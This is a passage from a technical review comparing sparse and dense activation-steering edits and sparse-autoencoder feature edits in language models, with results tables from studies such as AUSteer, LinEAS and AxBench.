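| Along $d$ with its overlap with $u$ removed: (3.61, 2.05, 2.71, 1.03) | 4 | 5.07 | 0 |

Editing only the first neuron disturbs formality the most, even though that neuron is the obvious choice for a sparse edit because it has the largest entry in $d$. Editing only the second neuron doesn't change formality, which doesn't depend on it, but this edit is two and a half times as long as the one along $d$, so it has a greater risk of disturbing other features. The last edit moves all four neurons, doesn't change formality and is barely longer than the shortest possible edit.

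A researcher can remove overlaps in this way only for features with known reading vectors, and there are too many features to protect them all. The practical aim is a vector that is nearly orthogonal to the features that later layers read on the texts in question. A sparse vector achieves this if its neurons contribute little to those readings, and a dense vector can achieve it if its neurons' contributions cancel out.

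Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personality traits in which steering vectors still interfered after they were made orthogonal to each other. This is consistent with the interference sum, which requires an edit to be orthogonal to the vectors that read other features. Making it orthogonal to the vectors that change those features doesn't guarantee this. Even when an edit meets the requirement, non-linear steps in later layers can still cause side effects.

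## Experiments that edit only a few neurons

In theory, a sparse edit could be cleaner than a dense one or do more damage, depending on the model. Experiments with four methods from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence. The methods edit different parts of the network, and only semi-nonnegative matrix factorization edits neurons in the sense of MLP hidden activations.

| Method | Coordinates it edits | Edit | Side effects measured |
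|---|---|---|---|
| AUSteer | Outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks | Multiplies up to 100 coordinates | Human ratings of text quality |
| Distributed Sparse Interventions | Outputs of attention heads | Adds a fixed amount to each chosen coordinate | Fluency and relevance, in one of two experiments |
| LinEAS | Outputs of normalisation layers | Rescales and shifts coordinates, about 1% of them in the sparse version | Perplexity and general knowledge |
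| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization | MLP neurons | Adds a pattern over 1% of a layer's neurons | Fluency |

### AUSteer: multiplying up to 100 coordinates

Feng and colleagues choose coordinates by how consistently they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they run the model once with the correct answer attached and once with a wrong one. Let $x_i^{j,+}$ and $x_i^{j,-}$ be the activations of coordinate $i$ in the two runs for question $j$. The share of questions on which the correct answer gives the higher activation is

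$$r_i^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(x_i^{j,+} > x_i^{j,-}\big)$$

and $r_i^-$ is the share on which it gives the lower one. A coordinate's score is the larger of the two. AUSteer keeps the $k$ highest-scoring coordinates from all layers. Counting signs makes the layers comparable, since activations tend to grow with depth.

The edit multiplies each chosen coordinate instead of shifting it:

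$$x_i \leftarrow (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \alpha r_i^+ \ \text{ or }\ -\alpha r_i^-$$

With a strength of $\alpha = 15$, AUSteer multiplies a coordinate by 13 if it is higher for the correct answer on 80 percent of questions, and by −11 if it is lower on 80 percent. Multiplying by −11 reverses the activation's sign, although Feng and colleagues argue that scaling preserves the sign and adapts to each input. The rule can also move a coordinate the wrong way. If its activation is −1 for correct answers and −2 for wrong ones, it counts as higher for correct answers, and multiplying by 13 turns −1 into −13. AUSteer therefore does more than move activations towards those of correct answers, and some of its success may come from tuning $k$ and $\alpha$ for each task.

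The most striking example concerns one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the researchers compared edits to the whole head with edits to single coordinates:

| Edit | Coordinates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.52% |
| ITI, which adds a fixed vector to the head | 128 | 71.56% |
| SADI, which adapts the edit to each input | 128 | 73.70% |
| One coordinate only | 1 | 74.53% |

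Steering four helpful coordinates together did better still, and adding two harmful ones lowered the accuracy again.

Steering the single coordinate beat SADI by only about 27 of the 3,270 test questions, and that coordinate was the best of 32 tried in its head. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.8 points, as large as the lead. In an example where the right answer was "yes", steering this coordinate made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. An edit that favours "yes" on every question would raise accuracy if the unsteered model answers "no" too often, even if the edit doesn't improve the model's comprehension of the questions.

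The next table shows average accuracy in the main experiments, which are broader and include three tests of commonsense reasoning and two of mathematics. CAA adds a difference in means to the residual stream.

| Method | Coordinates | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| ITI | 128 or 256 per head | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| CAA | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
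| SADI | 128 or 256 per head | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer, attention heads | up to 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer, MLP outputs | up to 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

AUSteer's advantage on open-ended text was larger in one test than in the other. The win-rate gain measures how much more often a judge model preferred the steered answers to the originals on 200 prompts.

| Measure | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
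|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, best other method | 86.32 | 99.33 | 78.07 |
| Detoxification, AUSteer on MLP outputs | 89.24 | 99.25 | 81.65 |
| Win-rate gain, best other method | 13.5 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| Win-rate gain, AUSteer on MLP outputs | 22.0 | 30.0 | 34.0 |

Feng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Gemma 2. When they kept the sparse selection but added a fixed vector instead of scaling, average accuracy fell from 83.96 to 82.05, still about a point above ITI and CAA, which also add fixed vectors. With scaling, the sparse edit beat SADI by about two points. So sparse selection seems to help with either kind of edit, but scaling contributes about as much. Choosing the right coordinates matters more than choosing few, because editing random coordinates gave an accuracy of only 79.08, less than a point above the unsteered model.

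A test on COPA, one of the commonsense tasks, seems to show directly that editing more coordinates is worse:

| Coordinates scaled in Llama 2 | 0 | under 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.8 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 70.8 | 70.4 |

But CAA changed 4,096 coordinates of the same model and scored 75.2 on this task. Dense edits can help, so the problem is more likely to be multiplying thousands of coordinates by large factors. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was at least 1, so even the weakest setting changed each chosen coordinate by about half its value or more. Unless the broader edits used weaker settings, they were also much larger in total.

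Tuning explains only part of the result. The best number of coordinates to edit ranged from 2 to 100 across models and tasks, but choosing that number and the edit strength from only 100 examples still gave Llama 2 an average of 61.03.

There is little evidence on side effects. Three annotators rated the steered text for fluency and diversity on a five-point scale, and AUSteer scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI. Feng and colleagues don't report whether an edit tuned for yes/no questions makes the model worse at arithmetic. They did find that edits for different tasks shared very few coordinates, unlike the edits for different concepts in Gemma 2 9B, most of which used the same 81.

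### Distributed Sparse Interventions: training the edit

Ernst and colleagues train their sparse edits to produce the right answer. Distributed Sparse Interventions, or DSI, starts from two sets of prompts for a task such as translating English words into French. One set includes ten worked examples and the other includes none. The method then has four steps:

1. For each attention-head coordinate, compute the difference $a'_i$ between its average activations with and without the examples.
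2. Compute a gradient $g_i$, which estimates how much the correct answer's score changes when the coordinate rises by a small amount. As in RelP, linear approximations make the gradient less erratic.
3. Select the $n$ coordinates with the largest expected effect, $g_i a'_i$.
4. Add $s_i a'_i$ to each coordinate, and adjust the multipliers $s_i$ to make the correct answer more likely, while keeping at most $n$ of them nonzero.

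The last stage minimises the usual prediction loss, $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$, on prompts without examples. It runs for up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points, and the chosen set can change during optimisation.

The method adjusts the edit repeatedly because the effects of changing several coordinates don't always add up. Suppose a later part of the model multiplies two activations, both equal to 3. Raising either one to 4 increases the product by 3, but raising both increases it by 7. A gradient computed before the edit predicts an increase of only 6. Recomputing the gradient after each change can account for the difference.

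Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six, the answer is not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. In the other six, the model picks a word from the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list with two animals. They compared DSI with function vectors, a method that averages the outputs of heads that matter across many tasks and adds the result to the residual stream at one layer. Each cell gives the average accuracy on the first group of tasks, then on the second.

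| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 28% | 4% / 3% | 1% / 12% |
| Function vector at its best layer | 57% / 63% | 33% / 43% | not tested |
| 64 coordinates, without step 4 | 66% / 73% | 53% / 65% | 72% / 74% |
| 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates, without step 4 | 84% / 85% | 80% / 83% | 88% / 85% |
| 64 coordinates, full method | 89% / 98% | 87% / 98% | 86% / 96% |
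| 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates, full method | 90% / 99% | 89% / 99% | 89% / 99% |

Editing between 1 and 64 coordinates, less than 0.1 percent of those available, was usually enough for a task, and the edited model often did as well as the unedited model with ten examples in its prompt. Spreading the edits over several layers helped when there were fewer than 64 coordinates, but one layer was enough for 64 or more.

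In the table, edits to more coordinates beat the 64-coordinate edits by 11 to 27 points without the training in step 4, but by only 1 to 3 points with it. Editing a few coordinates can therefore work nearly as well as editing thousands, but only after direct optimisation, which function vectors don't get. The total size of the edits doesn't explain the improvement, because the trained edits were not consistently larger than the untrained ones.

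These tasks measure only whether the model's first predicted token is correct. An edit that made the model translate every word into French would get a perfect score on the translation task, regardless of how it changed the model's output on other prompts.

*AxBench*, the steering benchmark described earlier, is more informative because its score also counts fluency and relevance. DSI matched recent dense methods when it could change as many coordinates as the residual stream has (2,304 or 3,584, depending on the model). It did roughly as well with 1,024 coordinates, but with 64 it matched only lower-scoring dense baselines. DSI therefore needed larger edits just to equal the recent dense methods, whereas sparse edits should have scored higher if they were much cleaner, because the benchmark penalises incoherent text.

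Ernst and colleagues grouped 150 concepts by how much their 256-coordinate edits overlapped, and most groups contained concepts with related meanings. One group contained references to music, food and social events. Two sparse edits are therefore most likely to overlap when their concepts are related, which is also when interference between them might be hardest to notice.

### LinEAS: a penalty on every change

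LinEAS, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, gives each coordinate its own scale and offset:

$$x_i' = \omega_i x_i + b_i$$

To make a model less toxic, training adjusts these numbers until each coordinate's activations on toxic sentences resemble its activations on harmless ones. It compares the two sets by sorting their values and pairing them in order:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x'_{i,(j)} - y_{i,(j)}\big)^2$$

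Here $x'_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$th smallest activation on the toxic sentences after the edit, and $y_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$th smallest on the harmless ones. If the values are 1 and 3 in one set and 2 and 4 in the other, $\Delta_i$ is 1. Training minimises the sum of these differences over all coordinates and layers, with all layers trained together, so it can account for how an early edit affects later layers.

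The sparsity comes from a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \big(|\omega_i - 1| + |b_i|\big)$$

A coordinate with $\omega_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$ is unchanged and adds no penalty. An optional second term penalises each layer's changes as a group, which can leave whole layers unedited.

Rodríguez and colleagues first tested LinEAS without any penalty, using 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences for training. The table gives results for Qwen-7B. The first two columns show the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic, first for an ordinary set of prompts and then for a harder set. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

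| Edit | Toxic, ordinary | Toxic, harder | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 25.16 | 10.67 | 74.26 |
| Difference in means, middle layer | 4.00 | 22.32 | 10.66 | 73.45 |
| Difference in means, every layer | 1.20 | 9.25 | 12.83 | 48.58 |
| Vector from a linear classifier | 2.97 | 20.68 | 9.56 | 74.20 |
| LinEAS without the penalty | 1.88 | 15.39 | 10.83 | 73.56 |

Applying the difference in means at every layer reduced toxicity most, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 25 points. A model can score low on toxicity simply because it has stopped writing sensible text.

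The researchers then gradually increased the penalty. With 1,000 training steps, they could cut the share of changed coordinates from nearly 100 percent to about 1 percent and keep a similar reduction in toxicity. Perplexity fell and MMLU rose as the edit became sparser. This is the best evidence from the four methods that sparse edits are cleaner, because the training sentences, the loss and the form of the edit stayed the same and the target effect hardly changed.

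This evidence is still limited, because the sweep covered one model with three runs per setting. There was also little damage to repair, since the edit without a penalty had lowered the MMLU score by only 0.7 points. Lower perplexity is also ambiguous. The vector from the linear classifier brought perplexity below that of the unsteered model, so an edit can make Wikipedia text easier to predict while still changing the model.

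The soft thresholding described earlier also shrinks the changes that it doesn't set to zero, so the sparse edits may have done less damage because they were smaller overall, not because they changed fewer coordinates. Comparing the sparse edits with dense edits trained under a penalty on squared changes could separate the two explanations, since that penalty shrinks changes without setting them to zero.

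Another experiment tested interference more directly by applying two edits at once. The researchers trained separate edits to Gemma 2 2B for five concepts, including elephants, football and fishing. They then combined the edits in pairs and had a judge model check whether continuations of "Once upon a time" contained both concepts.

| Method | Continuations with both concepts |
|---|---|
| An older method that trains each layer separately | 1.3% |
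| LinEAS without the penalty | 16% |
| LinEAS with the penalty | 19% |
| Asking for both concepts in the prompt | 17% |

The sparsity penalty made the edits slightly easier to combine but made each edit slightly less effective on its own. Nearly all of the improvement over the older method came from training the layers together.

### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization

Shafran and colleagues look for groups of neurons that are often active together, without labels. They record the hidden activations of one MLP in a table $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

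$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as a pattern over neurons. Each column of $Y$ lists how much of each feature a token contains. Suppose two features in a four-neuron layer are $(2,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$. A token with coefficients 3 and 1 then has the activation vector

$$3\,(2,1,0,0) + 1\,(0,0,1,-1) = (6,3,1,-1)$$

The entries of $Z$ can be negative because neuron activations can be, but the coefficients must be nonnegative. The method therefore builds each token's activations only by adding features, which tends to make the features easier to interpret.

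The algorithm alternates between two updates. It finds the best $Z$ by least squares while holding $Y$ fixed, then holds $Z$ fixed and multiplies each entry of $Y$ by a nonnegative factor. At every training step it keeps only the largest 1 percent of entries in each feature, which is 143 of 14,336 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The main experiments used 100 features learned from 200 sentences.

To test steering, the researchers added each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". They adjusted the strength to reach seven fixed levels of KL divergence from the model's original predictions, and tried both the feature and its negative. A judge model rated the text from 0 to 2 for the feature's concept and for fluency, and the researchers kept each feature's best combined score. Using the same KL levels for every method made the comparison fairer, because no method could score higher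 just by changing the output more.

The features from the factorization steered better than SAE features at every layer tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They often matched or beat a difference in means computed from 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. In later layers, however, each feature's description came from the tokens that its vector makes most and least likely, so the test there partly measures whether steering produces words that the vector was already known to favour.

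The researchers also varied sparsity in Llama-3.1-8B, which isolates the effect of sparsity better than comparing different methods. The scores combine concept and fluency, with a maximum of 2.

| Entries kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

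The sparsest features did best at every layer. The differences between 1 and 5 percent are small relative to the sampling error. At layer 23, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across features, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 for 100 features. Even the 10 percent version is sparse, so the table has no dense edit for comparison. Changing the cut-off during training also changes which features the method finds, so the three rows may involve different concepts.

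In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons that no other day used. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups separately and measured the change in each day's score as the next token.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Core shared by all seven days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |
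| Only in "Tuesday" | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in "Thursday" | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in "Sunday" | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the core neurons makes every day more likely, so including them in an edit for one day would also promote the other six. Leaving them out still doesn't isolate the day, because Tuesday's own neurons lowered the scores of other days much more than they raised Tuesday's. This effect is useful for replacing one day with another, since only one can be the next word. It also shows that a neuron can affect a feature whose vector doesn't include it.

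### What else differs between sparse and dense edits

In most of these comparisons, the sparse edit has advantages other than sparsity. AUSteer adapts its strength to each input, which a fixed vector can't do. DSI trains its edit on the task, while a function vector is only an average of head outputs. Factorization and difference in means both rely on example sentences, but factorization looks for patterns that recur across many tokens, while a difference in means also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two sets of sentences.

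Several of the results also show only how well the edit achieved its intended effect. A higher score on COPA or a better translation doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same. Checking that requires prompts on which the edit should make no difference, and only the LinEAS experiments included a broad test of this kind.

The factorization's edit is sparse over MLP neurons, but later layers receive only the weighted sum of those neurons' output vectors, which is generally as dense in the residual stream as a difference in means. Two edits with the same sum have exactly the same effects, including side effects, even if one changes 100 neurons and the other changes 10,000.

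Sparsity can therefore help only by restricting which residual vectors an edit can produce. A method limited to 143 neurons has to build its vector from those neurons' output vectors, which the model already uses. This may keep the edit away from directions that the MLP never writes to, and it leaves the method less room to fit noise in a small set of examples. Neither benefit would depend on the unedited neurons staying undisturbed.

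### What sparsity means in an attention head

Attention heads raise a more basic problem because their coordinates are not a privileged basis. Rotating a head's coordinates and adjusting the matrices on either side to match does not change the model's behaviour, but it can turn an edit to one coordinate into an edit to all 128.

Conversely, an edit that adds a fixed vector to all 128 coordinates of a head changes only one coordinate once the head is rotated so that its first axis lies along that vector. Likewise, a fixed edit spread over ten heads needs at most ten coordinates if each head can be rotated separately. So when Feng and colleagues found that editing one coordinate worked better than editing the whole head, they had found a better direction within the head. Whether either direction counts as sparse or dense depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

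Sparsity across heads is easier to interpret, because each head has its own pattern of attention and a rotation can't mix different heads without changing the model. But DSI's 64 coordinates were spread over many heads, so its edits were less concentrated by this measure than by a count of coordinates.

Training might still have made some head coordinates special, as it does in the residual stream. Rotating each head's coordinates at random and running DSI again would test this. If 64 of the new coordinates worked just as well, the original ones would not be special, and the result would mean only that an optimiser needs about 64 adjustable numbers to switch on a task. The same control would be useful for the residual stream, where *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that refusal vectors can keep most of their effect without most of their entries.

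### A fair test

A fair comparison of sparse and dense edits would use the MLP neurons in one layer, where each coordinate is one neuron and counting coordinates therefore has a fixed meaning. Both edits would add a fixed vector, and researchers would train them on the same examples with the same loss. Only the constraint would differ. For example, the sparse edit could have a limit on the number of neurons it changes, and the dense edit could have a penalty on its squared length. Researchers would tune both equally thoroughly on separate data.

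*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* comes close to this design for sparse codes. It compares drift between two autoencoders that differ only in their penalty, which produces zeros in one and acts on squared size in the other. Both steered about equally far towards the target. None of these studies reports the same comparison for neurons.

A fair comparison of side effects also requires setting the strengths so that both edits have the same effect on the target for new prompts. *CANS* (2026), a method that scales MLP neurons, chooses its edits by trading off two estimates for each neuron: how much scaling it would help the target behaviour and how much it would alter the model's general capability. Such a method could favour few neurons or many, so it is a useful check on the assumption that fewer is better.

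If a sparse edit outperforms a dense one, two controls would help explain why. The first is a dense edit of the same length, which tests whether the sparse edit does less damage only because it is smaller. The second is an edit with equally few nonzero entries in a randomly rotated version of the neuron space, which has just as few adjustable numbers but changes nearly all the neurons. If this second control did as little damage as the neuron-sparse edit, the benefit would come from having few numbers to fit. If it did more damage, the neurons themselves would matter.

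## Editing with features from sparse autoencoders

Editing one feature from a sparse autoencoder, as in the French edit in Gemma, changes one entry of the sparse code but usually changes every coordinate of the activation vector. If such an edit can be clean, then a clean edit doesn't have to be neuron-sparse.

### The training loss

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train their SAEs to minimise

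$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation vector and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which can't be negative. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction. The researchers fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could double the length of each direction and halve the matching feature's activation, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

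The penalty also shrinks the features that stay active. If only one feature is in use and $x$ projects onto its direction with value $a$, the best activation minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The French vector $(4,2,2,1)$ from the four-neuron example has $a = 5$. With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE would set the feature to 4.5 and rebuild the vector as $(3.6, 1.8, 1.8, 0.9)$. Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 2, avoids this shrinkage because its loss penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their values (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). Neither loss trains features to have clean effects when edited.

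### Three ways to edit a feature

An SAE never rebuilds an activation vector perfectly. Write the part it misses as $e = x - \hat x$. The main ways of editing feature $i$ differ in how much they change it and in what happens to $e$:

| Edit | New activation vector | Error $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature's direction with strength $\alpha$ | $x + \alpha d_i$ | Kept |
| Clamp the feature to the value $s$, then add $e$ back | $x + (s - f_i)\,d_i$ | Kept |
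| Encode, set the feature to $s$, decode | $\hat x + (s - f_i)\,d_i$ | Lost |

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the English token $(1,2,0,1)$ as $(1,2,0.5,1)$, with the French feature inactive. Adding 5 units of French and clamping the feature to 5 both give $(5,4,2,2)$. Decoding without adding back the reconstruction error gives $(5,4,2.5,2)$, where the extra 0.5 in the third coordinate is unrelated to French. On a token where the French feature is already at 5, adding 5 raises it to 10, but clamping it to 5 leaves it unchanged.

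Discarding the autoencoder's reconstruction error can make a language model's predictions much worse. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without editing any features, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

Researchers can also steer by changing many sparse features at once, each by its average difference between French and English texts. If they keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error and allow negative feature values, this is again ordinary steering with the fixed vector $\sum_i \Delta_i d_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction.

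Putting an existing steering vector through the encoder to see which features it contains can give misleading results. Suppose French text has the French feature at 5 and English text has an English feature at 3. The steering vector is $5d_F - 3d_E$. The encoder's ReLU can't output $-3$, so the code omits the English feature. The encoder's biases are also suited to ordinary activation vectors, whereas a difference between two of them lacks everything they have in common. Encoding the activations from each kind of text separately and then subtracting the codes avoids both problems.

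### Early evidence

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether SAE features allow smaller edits. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be "Bob". They also ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then moved a chosen set of features $F$ in the first run to their values in the second:

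$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in F}\big(f_i(\bar x) - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

where $\bar x$ is the activation vector from the Vanessa sentence. The baseline made the same kind of edit with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. At layer 11, the SAE features brought the model equally close to its Vanessa predictions with fewer changes and a smaller total edit. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so the sparse code did help. However, dictionaries with a larger penalty couldn't get as close to the target, because they reconstructed less of the activation vector. The experiment also didn't measure what the edits would do to other text.

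In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues tried a more practical edit, which Shi and colleagues describe. They trained a linear classifier to identify people's professions from a language model's activations, using texts in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They then found the SAE features that mattered to the classifier, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. A person inspected each feature and zeroed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, 55 in Pythia-70M and 43 in Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the accuracy on balanced data for the group that the classifier handled worst.

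| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Features removed by a person | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, then classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Features removed using balanced data | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons removed using balanced data | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 91.9% | 93.1% |

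Removing random features made no difference, so the improvement came from choosing the right ones. The comparison with neurons is less conclusive, because the researchers set features to zero but set neurons to their average activations. They also didn't try removing a gender direction found from labelled examples, the obvious dense alternative.

### Erasing private facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons and SAE features. They invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, and wrote six versions of a question about each. They trained Gemma 2 models on these facts, then tried to erase the facts by setting weights in the MLP's output matrix to zero.

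The neuron method removed the whole output vector of every neuron linked to a fact. The feature method used the large entries of an SAE feature's vector to decide which weights to remove. The results were approximately:

| Result | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails to give the fact | 65% | 80% |
| Model fails to give it when the question is rephrased | 25% | 70% |
| Model answers unrelated questions correctly | 20% | 70% |
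| Increase in perplexity | 30% | 10% |

The feature method did better on every measure, but neither edit was clean. The neuron method was a weak baseline, since it left the model unable to answer most unrelated questions. The feature method used only entries above a threshold, so its edit was also sparse. The experiment suggests that an SAE can help choose which weights to change, but it doesn't test an edit with a dense feature vector.

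Chen and colleagues also set single features and neurons to zero while the model ran. Removing one feature of the residual stream reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. But they removed the feature by replacing the activation vector with a reconstruction, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction error.

### Suppressing a concept partially

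Setting a unit to zero removes everything it contributes, including its contribution to other concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose reducing each activation only as far as it points to the target concept:

$$x_i \leftarrow \big(1 - P(\text{target}\mid x_i)\big)\,x_i$$

One editing method uses how often a unit takes a given value for each concept to estimate the probability that an activation came from the target concept. It reduces the activation by that percentage, but leaves it unchanged if it is far from the target's usual range. For example, if the target is sports and an activation of 8 is 75 percent likely to come from a sports story, the edit reduces it to 2. If the activation is equally likely under four news topics, the edit reduces it only to 6.

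The researchers applied this rule to SAE features and neurons (their term for coordinates of the hidden state) in Gemma 2 2B. They used five classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. Their selectivity score is the drop in accuracy for the target concept minus the average drop for the other concepts. The table shows their results, averaged over the five tasks, for an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which about 93 are active at a time.

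| Edit | Selectivity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates set to zero | 11 points | 18.3 |
| Coordinates partially suppressed | 16 points | 0.28 |
| SAE features set to zero | 28 points | 3.8 |
| SAE features partially suppressed | 41 points | 0.18 |

Partial suppression reduced the damage to perplexity far more than switching to SAE features did. The SAE mainly improved selectivity, and much more reliably with partial suppression. Across several SAEs, tasks and measures, features beat coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons with partial suppression, but in only 19 of 40 when the units were set to zero. Since the hidden state has no privileged basis, these results don't show how SAE features compare with MLP neurons.

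In image generators, a crude edit can give poor results even when it uses a good feature. Shi and colleagues describe SAE methods that erase a concept by multiplying its features by negative numbers. Between 43 and 61 percent of the resulting images had visible flaws, compared with 1 to 2 percent before the edit. For one method, using the features only to find the affected parts of the image, and then replacing those parts, reduced the share of flawed images from 57 to 16 percent.

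### Emotions and MLP neurons

Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare SAE features with MLP neurons in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*. They tried to make two models express six emotions, such as anger and fear. The neuron edit multiplied the activations of the neurons with the highest attribution scores, while the SAE edit set one feature to a high constant. GPT-4 rated the emotion in the text before and after each edit. The table shows how often the edits succeeded.

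| Model and layer | Neurons | SAE feature | Difference in means | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 38% | none found | 100% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 34% | 98% | 83% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 47% | 73% | 62% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 48% | 96% | 47% | 27% |

The neuron edit made the name of the emotion more likely but not its synonyms, whereas the SAE edit made both more likely. But the SAE edit depends on the dictionary containing the right feature, and at layer 5 of Llama the researchers found no such feature for these emotions. Difference in means needs no dictionary and worked every time at that layer.

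These success rates measure only whether the edit produced the target emotion. A strong enough edit can produce the emotion and still ruin the text. When Han and colleagues set the anger feature to 100, the model just repeated "anger", though they found this useful for working out what a feature means.

### AxBench and a reply

*AxBench* compared SAEs with stronger alternatives and found that the SAEs did poorly. The test covered 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. All the concepts came from lists of labels for the SAEs' features, which should have favoured the SAEs. For every concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose each method's best steering strength and the other half to test it.

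The steering score runs from 0 to 2. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
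| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept greatly improved detection but not steering. The researchers attributed part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which often describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas.

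A few features can be very effective even when the average effect is low. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48 percent, and suppressing a single refusal feature raised it to 93 percent. The test didn't check broadly for side effects.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. They relabelled the features for Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by checking which posts each feature was active in, then kept the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to LoRA's result in *AxBench* (about 0.6 for this model), though prompting still did better. The SAE features in the original benchmark had scored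 between 0.14 and 0.19.

*AxBench*, however, tests whether an SAE can steer towards a chosen concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen test whether an SAE's best-labelled features steer as their labels suggest. Only in *AxBench*, therefore, does an SAE score lower for lacking a good feature for a concept. The new labels were also simpler, which may be why prompting scored higher with them too. The same approach failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

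They also varied the sparsity of the code, and SAEs with only about ten active features per token didn't steer much better than less sparse ones. So although Cunningham and colleagues found that some sparsity helped, more of it doesn't necessarily give better edits.

Even successful steering could push a feature's topic into unrelated answers. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. With a China feature turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage.

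### Choosing a feature before the edit

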